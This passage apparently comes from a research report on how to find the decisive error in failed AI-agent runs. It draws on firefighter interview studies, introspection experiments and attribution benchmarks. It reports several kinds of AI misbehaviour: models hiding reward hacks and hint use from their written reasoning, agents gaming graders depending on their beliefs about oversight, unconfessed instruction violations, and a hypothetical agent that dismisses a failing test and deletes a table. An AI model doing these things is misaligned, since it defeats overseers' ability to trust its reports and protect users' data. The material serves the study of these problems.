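Researchers could test whether the pattern depended on the pace of city firefighting by studying forest fires. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, studied the teams in charge of a group of fires that burned more than 25,000 acres and took about 4,000 people to fight. Two observers lived with the teams for eight days. They questioned 17 decision makers about 110 decision points, some during the fire and others months later. The median decision took between five minutes and an hour, although nearly a third took less than 30 seconds.

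The researchers coded how each person had understood the situation separately from how that person had chosen what to do. At 51% of the decision points, they found that the decision maker had used recognition for both and had not compared options side by side. At 45%, the decision maker had compared at least two courses of action.

One supervisor made both kinds of decision. After leading 80 people down into a creek bed to escape a fire, he noticed that the crews were resting and looking around at the flames. Without deliberating, he told them to clear the brush, which kept them busy and made room for emergency fire shelters. Soon afterwards he spent several minutes deciding whether to stay. A bare cliff protected them from fire on one side, but burning logs might roll off it. A scout had found a more open, gravelly spot downstream, and the supervisor eventually moved everyone there.

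The fall from 81% in the city study to 51% here may exaggerate the difference between the two settings. Taynor and colleagues coded a decision as a comparison if it involved any comparison, even though recognition also played a part in 41 of the 54 decisions they coded this way. They point out that the earlier study's simpler scheme would have counted more of these decisions as recognition.

People also compared courses of action more often when dealing with other parts of the organisation (61% of such decisions) than when doing their own specialist job (38%). Taynor and colleagues attribute this to expertise, since these men had spent decades fighting fires and less time managing organisations. Their explanation fits the theory, but negotiation may require more deliberation however experienced someone is. An earlier study of city fire commanders, which they cite, gives better evidence because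 it compared experienced and inexperienced people on the same kind of decision. It found that novices deliberated more about their options.

The method has since spread beyond firefighting. The *Critical Decision Method* page on Gary Klein's website lists healthcare and the military among the fields that use it. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes and critiques its use with programmers expert at debugging complex computer systems, a task closer to diagnosing a failed agent. Software companies have also adopted similar questions for their reviews after outages. A 2016 guide from Etsy, an online marketplace, encourages reviewers to ask what engineers saw and expected at the time.

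### How reliable are the accounts?

An account can be wrong because the expert misremembers what happened or misunderstands their own reasons, or because the researcher misreads what the expert said. Most of the available figures concern this last source of error.

In the forest fire study, two coders independently classified 18 decision points. They agreed on 17 of the 18 (94%) about how the person had chosen an action, and on 16 (89%) about whether the person had recognised the situation. The city study had no formal check of this kind, although several researchers reviewed each analysis.

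Plant and Stanton, in *A Qualitative Exploration of Critical Incidents*, report similar figures from research on helicopter pilots. They sorted short pieces of interview text by whether each concerned the pilot's knowledge, the pilot's actions or information from the outside world. Coders agreed with each other 86% of the time, and a coder who repeated the task matched the first attempt 83% of the time over a four-week period. They also developed a scheme with 33 categories from interviews with 20 pilots, and three coders using it matched the lead author's choices between 80% and 85% of the time. These are raw percentages, so unlike the kappa values for agent benchmarks, they include agreement by chance.

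High agreement between coders means that different people classify the same text in much the same way. It doesn't mean that the pilot remembered the flight correctly, or that another interviewer would have marked the same decision points. The second problem is real, because Klein and colleagues describe their own identification of decision points as "largely inferential". Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, also complains that the two main publications on the method contain too little about how to analyse the interviews.

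Taynor and colleagues came closer to testing memory. They collected 50 of their decision points in interviews during the fire, 28 three months later and 32 after five months. Decisions described in the later interviews seemed slower, with a median time in the 5-to-60-minute range instead of 1 to 5 minutes. They also seemed less automatic, with immediate recognition followed by automatic action making up 23% of them, compared with 38% of those described during the fire. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the researchers combined the data.

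That is weak evidence that memories stayed accurate. The samples were small, and both differences are in the direction we would expect if people forget their quick decisions or later remember them as more deliberate. The percentages are also puzzling, because both are higher than the study's overall figure for such decisions, 22%. Most importantly, the earlier and later interviews covered different decisions. A proper test of memory would involve asking the same person about the same decision twice, and ideally comparing both answers with a recording.

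How an interviewer asks a question can also shape the answer. Klein and MacGregor warn that people given a list of possible causes tend to think the list is more complete than it is. The annotators of agent failures in Qi and colleagues' benchmark faced a similar risk because they all saw the same steps proposed by language models.

### Do people know why they acted?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have little idea what caused their own behaviour. In one well-known demonstration, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but nobody mentioned position when asked why. They gave plausible reasons that could not have been true, apparently without knowing that they were guessing.

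Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the accuracy of such reports depends on what people are asked. People can describe thoughts they were paying attention to, especially at the time or soon afterwards. They are much less reliable about things they never noticed, because they have to work out an answer as an outsider would.

Klein and colleagues designed their questions with this debate in mind. They asked each officer to recreate what he had been seeing, hearing and thinking at a particular moment, rather than simply asking why he had done something. They argue that the officers were not just trying to please them, because officers who heard about an alternative firmly denied having considered it. Even so, they present the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for their theory.

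A stronger defence is that naming a decision takes less self-knowledge than explaining it. The officer in the burning house could reliably say that he had ordered his crew out, and they could confirm it. His "sixth sense" may be a poor explanation for the order, but that does not cast doubt on the order or its timing. Nisbett and Wilson's findings are therefore much less of a problem if the aim is only to list the decisions in an incident.

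This defence doesn't cover everything researchers have taken from the interviews. When an officer says that he never compared two options, he is describing his own thinking during a few hurried seconds, and he might have forgotten a brief comparison. The theory of recognition-primed decisions depends on such statements. The defence also doesn't cover the claim that one decision mattered more than another, since that depends on what would have happened otherwise. The officer may understand fires well enough to judge this, but making the decision gave him no special access to the answer. An AI agent's account of its own run raises the same doubts, and others that don't apply to people.

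### Hindsight and local rationality

Both people in the interview already know how the incident ended, which can distort their view of it. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about little-known historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the war had ended, but gave different groups different endings. Then he asked how likely each ending had been, given the evidence in the text. People gave a higher probability to the ending they believed was true, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

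Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found a similar effect in memory. They had people predict what would happen during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had since taken place, they tended to remember being more confident about it than they had been.

Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome look easier to foresee than it was. An investigator who knows that a floor collapsed will notice every earlier sign of a fire in the basement, and may blame an officer for missing signs that were hard to interpret at the time. The interview cannot remove this knowledge, but a timeline helps because it lets the interviewer ask about each moment using only the information the expert had by then. Some questions still invite hindsight, such as the one asking fire commanders what was missing if a decision "was not the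 best".

Accident investigators have a related principle, called local rationality, that people usually do what makes sense to them given their goals, their knowledge and what they can see at the time. Investigators therefore ask why an action seemed reasonable as well as why it was wrong. Plant and Stanton credit the safety researcher Sidney Dekker with the view that one cannot properly understand a decision without explaining why it made sense to the person who made it.

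One of their pilots, for example, got an engine fire warning. He followed the procedure and discharged a fire extinguisher into the engine. The warning stopped and then came back, so he used the second extinguisher. When it returned again, he landed at the nearest airport. Engineers later found an electrical fault in the warning system and no fire. In hindsight, he didn't need either extinguisher, but he could see only the warnings at the time, and an unnecessary landing is far better than ignoring a real fire.

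Asking why an action made sense can also uncover causes that the action itself does not show. At a fire in a plastics factory, a captain on the roof reported that the fire was getting out of hand at the back. He felt that the commander did not take the report seriously, so he climbed down and repeated it in person. The commander did not know that a much larger wing stood behind the two-storey section he could see, and the captain was not used to working with him. Klein and colleagues suggest that both facts played a part. An investigator who knows them could recommend better building plans for commanders or clearer radio reports, as well as more attention to warnings.

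Local rationality is a limited guide to causes. An action can make sense to the person who took it and still be the mistake that decided the outcome, so understanding the action does not settle whether correcting it would have helped. People can also invent good reasons afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. And some errors do not come from a judgement at all. Another of Plant and Stanton's pilots started a helicopter's engine without realising it when he should have been checking that the switches were off. When he then tested the throttle, as the checklist required, the engine surged loudly. He could not have reported a reason for starting the engine, so it was more useful to ask about the conditions. He told the interviewers that the crew had been rushing.

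### Finding expertise and finding fault

The critical decision method was meant to reveal what experts know. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, recalls that its creators wanted to find out how people manage to make hard decisions under pressure, at a time when much research looked for people's failings. So the city study examined how the officers had decided, without trying to judge whether they had been right. Interviewers welcomed stories about mistakes, but mainly because a mistake can show what knowledge a task requires.

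Researchers interviewed paramedics and compiled a list of the signs that experts use to recognise a heart attack before the standard symptoms appear. This list became the basis of a training video. Other studies compared how novices and experts saw the same situation. One sponsor abandoned plans for a computer system that would imitate data analysts because of an account of what the analysts actually did.

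This focus also affects what people are willing to tell an interviewer. Klein and MacGregor found that experts were often suspicious at first but came to enjoy the interviews, partly because they could tell the stories they were proud of. The same questions might get less honest answers in a disciplinary inquiry, because someone who expects to be blamed has good reason to leave things out.

None of the stages identifies the one step that caused a failure. The city interviews produced an average of five decision points per incident, and the researchers did not rank them by their effect on the outcome. Taynor and colleagues came a little closer by asking forest firefighters to choose their most critical or important decisions. The firefighters chose 68 of the 110 decision points, and the interviewers chose the other 42. The two sets were similar in speed and in how automatic the decisions were,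 but the researchers did not test whether the firefighters and the interviewers would have picked the same decisions. To find a decisive error in such a list, an investigator would still have to work out, for each decision, how the incident would have ended if the expert had acted differently.

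## Can an AI agent be questioned about its own run?

In some ways an AI agent is easier to interview than a person. An investigator can give it the exact transcript, ask about one step, and use a fresh copy of the agent for each question so that earlier questions don't affect later answers. The investigator can also ask fifty copies the same question and count how often each answer appears. If the transcript stops right after the step in question, hindsight can't distort the agent's answers as it does in interviews with people.

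If the log preserves exactly what the model read and wrote, the same model will repeat almost the same internal calculations when it rereads the log. This often isn't possible, because the log is incomplete or the developer has since replaced the model.

The main problem is that the agent may answer only by reading its transcript, as an outsider would. Suppose an investigator asks the billing agent why it dismissed the failing test at step 5, and it replies that the test looked unreliable. The transcript contains a similar remark, so any other reader could have given the same answer. Philosophers use "privileged access" to mean a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without observing their own behaviour. If language models have no such access, there is little reason to question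 the agent instead of another model.

An agent's account of a step can be reasoning it wrote during the run, an explanation it gave when asked afterwards, or a report its developer trained it to give. These accounts go wrong in different ways, so the evidence for each has to be considered separately.

### A simulated pilot that explained itself

Researchers were working on this problem long before language models. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, described Debrief, a system that explained the decisions of a program flying simulated fighter aircraft. Human pilots usually have to justify their key decisions after a mission, and Johnson wanted the program to do the same. The program used if-then rules, which fired more than 6,000 times in a typical run, so a list of the firings would have been useless as an explanation. The program also could not inspect its own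 rules. Debrief therefore found the reasons for the program's decisions by experiment.

In Johnson's example, the simulated pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on the radar. Another aircraft confirms that it is hostile, and the pilot shoots it down. Afterwards a user selects the statement "I started using my weapons" and asks for the reason. Debrief answers in these stages:

1. It recalls the situation at that moment from a record of the program's working memory.
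2. It disconnects the program from the flight simulator and lets it decide again, to check that it makes the same choice.
3. It removes facts from the situation one at a time and repeats the decision. If the program now does something else, the missing fact mattered.

This took seven simulations, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find out which facts about it mattered. Those facts included its hostile identity and the pilot's authorisation to attack. Debrief also reported that the pilot might have flown closer in a slightly different situation.

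The method had trouble when the reason for an action was the absence of something. If a pilot fires because no friendly aircraft is nearby, there may be no fact to remove, unless the programmers have made the system record the absence. Removing facts one at a time can also miss a reason when either of two facts would have been enough to produce the action. Both problems also arise in deciding which step of a failed run was decisive.

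Johnson showed the explanations to fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve, who found them very helpful for judging whether the program behaved properly. The pilots often wanted to know why it believed something as well as why it acted, so Johnson added questions about beliefs.

Debrief's answers were trustworthy because they came from repeating the decision. This is harder with a language model, because its situation is described in thousands of words rather than a list of facts. The model may also choose differently each time it is given the same text, so an investigator has to compare how often it makes each choice.

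Researchers use this approach to study models' general tendencies. *why do models task game* looks at agents that pursue a good score in ways the user may not have wanted. It found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to do this depended on what the model believed about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. This explains a pattern across many tasks, but an investigator of one failed run would have to vary the conditions of that run.

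### Reasoning written during the run

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. An investigator can read this reasoning without questioning the agent, and the agent wrote it before the outcome was known. But the reasoning may leave out things that influenced the action.

Researchers test this by giving a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint probably influenced its answer, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed account isn't necessarily more complete.

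Both models are now old. Using a hint is also a kind of cheating, which a model may have learned not to mention, whereas an agent has less reason to leave out an ordinary misreading. Whether or not an agent's notes describe its reasons accurately, they also affect the run directly, as the billing agent's reversed note did.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The reasoning used terms related to hacking 61% less often, yet features associated with hacking became 26% more common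 in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% refers to vocabulary, and the number of hacks that the model openly discussed may have fallen much less. If hacks rose by 26% overall, as those features did, the ones it openly discussed fell by only about 10%, while those it didn't discuss roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, discussion of hacks stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Still, an outside investigator seldom knows whether a model's training included similar pressure, so if the model's reasoning doesn't mention a motive, that is weak evidence that the motive played no part.

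### Does the agent know more than another reader?

Researchers test for privileged access by comparing a model's answers about itself with those of someone else who has the same text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) did this with a model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. A model wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature, and other models judged that temperature from the same prompt and sentence. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* explains, a model that has just written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reports a high temperature whatever the setting is. It is apparently guessing from the text, as anyone could, although an earlier experiment had seemed to show that a model could identify its temperature correctly.

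Other comparisons have had different results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes how Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues, however, found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

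Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text, while asking it about a particular word. Lindsey subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented the concept. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations in a different conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

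With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes does not explain the detections.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked a question closer to what an investigator would ask. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model must have been using some trace of its earlier internal state. The injection had made that trace false, so the model claimed a word it had not chosen.

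In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that results like these show awareness of internal states. They repeated the injection test on openly available models and added trials without an injection, in which they told the model, for example, that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two models that had passed the original test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, also reported injections in these trials. When they let the models choose between a manipulated prompt, a manipulated internal state and no manipulation, neither model could reliably tell the two manipulations apart. The models may therefore have noticed that something was unusual without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

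*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and which position in the text it names. This is better evidence that such reports depend on the model's internal state and not just on the visible text, although noticing a disturbance is much easier than explaining a decision.

Lindsey also warns that models may have made up much of the detail in their answers, such as descriptions of how an injected thought felt. An agent may correctly sense that it meant to delete a table but still invent the reason, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. A model that detects a strong, artificial signal only a fifth of the time can't yet be relied on to report its own motives. However, the most capable models in Lindsey's study did best, and newer ones may do better.

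### Recognising its own mistakes

An investigator may want to ask the agent where it went wrong. Models often miss errors in their own reasoning that they would catch in someone else's. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether this depends on the role that the agent's software assigns to each passage of text, such as the user's message, a tool's output or the model's own thought.

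Researchers planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own thought and kept only tasks where the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 tasks in each. In 10 of the 12, presenting the claim as coming from at least one of these other sources significantly raised the share of answers that explicitly rejected it, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The largest gain was on logic puzzles, where Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own thought, but did so 93% of the time when it also appeared as a user's message.

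Drawing attention to the claim was not enough. In one set of arithmetic problems, repeating it inside the model's own thought raised the rate by only about 7 points, which could easily be chance. General warnings that earlier thoughts might contain errors did not help much either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp count this experiment among the controlled tests of how an agent's history affects its behaviour, because it changes only the apparent source of the words.

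Relabelling did not significantly change the models' final answers. They often recalculated the correct result without mentioning the false claim. An agent can therefore fail to point out an error even when it can work out the right answer, so an investigator shouldn't take its silence as evidence that the step was sound.

In the billing case, an investigator could show the agent its note on the exchange rates as if a colleague had written it. That might expose the error, but only if the investigator already suspects the note. The investigator could instead relabel every claim in turn, but the main experiments relabelled only false claims, so they do not show how often a model would reject a true one. The benefit may also be small for some newer models. In a small additional test, DeepSeek-R1 found the planted error every time without relabelling.

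### Reports the model was trained to give

Developers can also train a model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking was asked for a "confession" after it answered. The model had to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it had followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate model scored the confession only for honesty. This score did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model could admit to cheating without losing reward.

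In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It added "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without making the sentences the right length. In its confession, the model wrote that the letter did not meet the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions, so the model failed to confess to a larger share of its violations. If it broke its instructions in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of the violations.

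OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting to the exploit was the easiest way to earn the reward for honesty. The result is encouraging, though OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data.

The main limitation of confessions for diagnosing failed runs is that the model usually did not confess when it was confused or had not realised it had made a mistake. Many decisive errors are of this kind. The billing agent might confess that it ignored a failing test or deleted a table without a backup, but it would probably not report the reversed rates, because it believed its note was right. A confession also may not identify the step where the run went wrong, because it is an assessment of the answer against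 its instructions.

### Which answers are useful?

An agent's answers help most when the investigator can check them against something else, or when the agent only has to interpret the text in front of it. For example, an investigator could stop the billing run after step 3 and ask twenty copies of the agent whether the rates are in dollars per euro or euros per dollar. If nearly all of them get it backwards, the misreading would probably affect whatever this agent did next. This conclusion doesn't depend on introspection, because the copies' answers show how the model reads the text.

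When an investigator asks an agent why it acted, the answer is a claim about cause. If the agent says it dismissed a test because the test looked unreliable, this implies that it would have taken a more reliable-looking test seriously. The investigator can check this hypothesis by making the test look more reliable and running the agent again.

| Question for the billing agent | How to use the answer |
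|---|---|
| Which configuration files did you read? | Check it against the log |
| What did you take the task to be? | Compare it with the bug report and with other copies' answers |
| Which way round are the rates? | Ask many copies, then check the second file |
| Why did you dismiss the failing test? | Treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing the conditions |
| Would you have deleted the table if you had known it was the only copy? | Treat it as a prediction and add that information to a new run |

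Even the log is a limited check, because it can show that a file reached the agent but not that the agent took any notice of it.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. Chen and colleagues worded the request to audit the reasoning in five ways, all with much the same meaning. Without relabelling, the share of answers that identified the planted error ranged from 10% to 33% depending on the wording. In another test, models hardly ever adopted a false claim that appeared as a stored memory, but adding an instruction to treat the memory as true and not check it raised one model's rate from 3.3% to 70%. Claude Opus 4.1 never reported an injected thought when Lindsey explained the experiment and injected nothing, but when asked whether it was "experiencing anything unusual", it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection.

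Models can also agree with the user too readily, a tendency known as sycophancy. Chen and colleagues cite research which found that most of the models tested trust a user's statement over one of their own about the same thing. An agent asked "Was step 5 the mistake?" may therefore say yes because the user suggested it. Factual questions can have the same effect. An agent asked "You read both files, didn't you?" may say yes when the log shows that it read only one. The experiments mostly used short problems and planted claims, so they do not show how large the effect would be in a real investigation.

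Copies of an agent are easy to make, so an investigator can check for agreeableness by asking separate copies the same question about different steps, including some that were probably sound. If the billing agent agrees that it made a mistake at step 1, where it only read the bug report, its agreement about step 5 is very weak evidence.

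## How often does a model that reads the transcript find the right step?

An investigator who doubts the agent's own account can give the transcript to another model and ask it to name the faulty step. This takes few resources because it doesn't require the original agent or a working copy of its environment. Researchers usually judge the model by its step accuracy, the share of failed runs in which it names the exact step that the benchmark marks as decisive.

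Most of them still test on Who&When. Its 184 failed runs come from 127 systems, but the same program assembled 126 of those systems, building a new team of agents for each task. Each of these teams contributed one short run. The other 58 runs are longer and all come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents.

### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures. In the simplest, called all-at-once, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. On the billing run, the model has the reversed exchange rates at step 3, the failing test at step 5 and the deleted table at step 9 all in view, so it can work out that the test was right and the note was wrong. But it may pick the deletion instead, because the deletion is much more conspicuous than the note. In a long log, the two lines that contradict each other may also be thousands of words apart. The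 model can also find the right passage but miscount the step number.

In the step-by-step procedure, the model reads one step at a time, together with everything before it, and stops at the first step it judges to be the decisive error. This focuses the model on a small piece of text, but it must judge each step without seeing the later ones. Nothing in the billing log contradicts the note at step 3, because the agent never opened the second configuration file. A model using this procedure would probably accept the note and stop at step 5, where the agent dismisses the test.

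One false alarm also ends the search. If the reader wrongly objects to a sound step with probability f, its chance of getting as far as step t is:

(1 − f)^(t − 1)

With f at 5%, the reader gets to step 3 about 90% of the time but to step 30 only 23% of the time. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Unless the software can reuse earlier work, reading a run of n steps to the end means processing n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 78 for the billing run and 435 for a run of 29 steps.

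Binary search takes less compute. The model decides whether the error is in the first or second half of the log, then does the same with the half it chose. A twelve-step log needs at most four questions, but the model cannot go back and correct a wrong answer. If it answers each question correctly 85% of the time, it gets all four right only 52% of the time. The first question may well be the hardest. In the billing run, the rates are reversed at step 3, in the first half, and the deletion is in the second half. A model that blames the deletion will never return to step 3.

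### The first results

In 2025, the best method for finding the step was to have the model read the transcript one step at a time, which identified the right step 14.2% of the time. Giving the model the whole transcript at once worked best for naming the responsible agent, with an accuracy of 53.5%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Naming the agent is easier because one agent takes many steps, so a model can name the right agent even when it picks the wrong step.

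The 14.2% is an average over short and long runs, with and without the reader knowing the correct answer to the task. Knowing the answer raised the accuracy of step-by-step reading on short runs from 15.3% to 25.5%. It made no real difference on long runs, where accuracy was 8.8% without the answer and 7.0% with it, a gap of one run.

Knowing the correct answer probably helps because the reader can look for the point where the team departed from it. From the correct invoice total, for example, the reader could infer that the billing agent had probably inverted the exchange rate, but not whether the note or the code caused the error. Developers working from a benchmark or a test suite usually have the answer, but someone checking what an agent did for a customer often doesn't.

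### How current models do

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on part of the Who&When benchmark. Judging from the percentages they report, they probably used 63 short runs and 28 long ones. Short runs in the benchmark average 9 steps, and long ones average 29.

| Model | Correct step, short runs | Correct step, long runs |
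|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 of 63 (52%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 of 63 (51%) | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 of 63 (51%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29 of 63 (46%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 of 63 (43%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |

These are small samples. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n runs is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% confidence interval (about two standard errors either way) is 40% to 65% for GPT-5.6 Terra on short runs and 21% to 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 on long runs. On the long runs, the best model found the right step in only four more runs than the worst, so the table can't be used to rank them. Who&When has 184 runs in total, but reliably distinguishing a model that finds the right step 50% of the time from one that finds it 40% of the time would take nearly 400 runs for each model, or fewer if both read the same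 runs.

This uncertainty is too small to explain the improvement since 2025, at least on short runs, where even the weakest of these models did much better than the 2025 models. But current models still miss the marked step in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones. They are better at naming the agent at fault. In the 28 long runs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 23 times but the right step only 10 times.

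More recent models have not clearly done better than this. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested all-at-once reading on the full set of 126 short runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found the right step between 45% and 50% of the time when the test was repeated.

### What counts as better than guessing

A score of 45% means little without knowing what a guess would score. If run i has n_i steps, choosing one at random is right with probability 1/n_i, so the expected accuracy over N runs is:

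(1/N) Σ 1/n_i

*CatchBench* reports a score of 0.119 for random guessing on its 126 runs. The methods in its main comparison scored from 0.048 to 0.452, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest. The top eight were all language models and scored at least 0.333. GPT-5.5's lead over the next three could be due to chance. Methods that used only the structure of a run, such as which steps later steps relied on, scored at most 0.211.

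Accuracy still depends on how the model reads the log, but the ranking of the three procedures has changed since 2025. *DeFA* tested them again with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max on all 184 runs of Who&When. The table shows the range across the three models.

| Procedure | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62–63% | 15–18% | 46–47% |
| Step-by-step | 41–47% | 22–27% | 41–42% |
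| Binary search | 55–64% | 32–38% | 45–50% |

Binary search now finds the exact step most often. About three in ten all-at-once answers are off by exactly one step. This could happen if the model understood the failure but miscounted the steps, or if it blamed the message just before or after the marked one.

Miscounting is more likely when the prompt does not number the steps. All-at-once reading did much better in *CatchBench* than in *DeFA*'s test. Even if every correct all-at-once answer in *DeFA*'s test came from a short run, accuracy on those runs would be at most 26%, compared with 33% to 45% for *CatchBench*'s top eight. The two tests used different models and prompts, and a detail such as numbering the steps might change a score as much as a better model would.

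Counting near misses as correct makes the results look better than they are. The three procedures came within three steps of the labeled step 59% to 73% of the time, but in a nine-step run, a random guess lands within three steps of a random target 63% of the time. If all 184 runs had the average length for their type, guessing would score about 50%. A margin of one step is more informative, because guessing would score about 24%, while the procedures scored 41% to 50%.

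### What the activations of small models contain

Zheng and colleagues also investigated whether a model's activations contain information about the faulty step that is missing from its answer. They used seven small open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. For every step in a log, they recorded the activations x at the end of the step and calculated a score:

s(x) = w · x + b

This classifier is called a linear probe. Zheng and colleagues used labelled runs to set the weights w and the constant b, then picked the step that the probe scored highest in each new run.

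The probes beat the models' own answers for all seven models, on both short and long runs. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the right step in at most 9 of the 63 short runs, however Zheng and colleagues asked, while its probe identified it in 30. On the 28 long runs, the figures were 2 and 8. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

The result shows that the activations contain usable information about which step the annotators marked, but not that the model had worked out why the run failed. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled failures, while the model answered without any such training. The probe may have learned what annotators tend to mark. According to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), for example, decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early. Position alone can't explain the probes' success, since ranking steps by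 position scored no more than 16% in *CatchBench*, but the kind of message or its wording might also contribute. A classifier trained on the same labels and given only the transcript's text would have been a useful comparison.

Zheng and colleagues could also attach a probe at two places in every layer, which makes dozens of places per model, and they do not state how they chose the one they reported. If they picked the one that scored best on the test runs, luck alone could have added several points.

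A further experiment gives better evidence that a model can use this information. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that select which earlier text to draw on. Zheng and colleagues found heads that tended to focus on the marked step and used a vote across them to pick a step in each run. They then pushed the heads with the most influence on the answer towards that step. The Qwen model's accuracy on short runs rose from 14% to 30%. The method needs no label for the run it is diagnosing, but the heads used in the vote were chosen using labels from other runs, so it is also partly a trained classifier that overrides the model's answer.

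For someone who only wants a diagnosis, asking a larger model works at least as well as using a probe. On short runs, the best probe scored 48% and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52% by answering directly, a difference of three runs. Nobody outside the companies that make closed models can probe them, so it is unclear whether those models have a similar gap between a probe's accuracy and that of their own answers.

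### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers can get more test runs, and more reliable labels, by causing the failures themselves. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) built 12,326 failed runs this way, covering text, images and video. They replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, add an instruction to the agent's prompt that makes it commit a particular kind of error, and let the run continue. They keep the run only if it now fails (*ReCast*, 2026). The *whowhen pro* dataset card lists 17 kinds of error, including hallucination, goal drift and repetitive looping. To make a similar test from the billing task, a researcher could take a run in which the agent fixed the bug and tell the agent at step 3 to note the rates the wrong way round.

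Planting an error gives a label without asking annotators to imagine a different run, but the label can still be wrong. Suppose the agent would succeed 90% of the time from the chosen point, and 30% of the time after the planted error. Then 70% of the altered runs fail and enter the benchmark, but 10% of all the altered runs would have failed anyway, which is about one in seven of the runs in the benchmark.

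Models score much higher on these runs. On 300 of the text runs, *DeFA* found that the three reading procedures identified the exact step 64% to 72% of the time, compared with 15% to 38% on Who&When with the same models. In *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), even Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small and old model, averaged 62% across the agent systems in the text portion.

Part of the difference is that the right step is easier to guess in the text runs, which have only about six records each. Always choosing the last step scores 49.4%. A score of 70% is therefore about 20 points better than that rule, while GPT-5.5's 45% in *CatchBench* is 33 points better than guessing. The comparison is rough because *DeFA* chose its 300 runs partly to cover different error positions, so the last-step rule may do worse on them.

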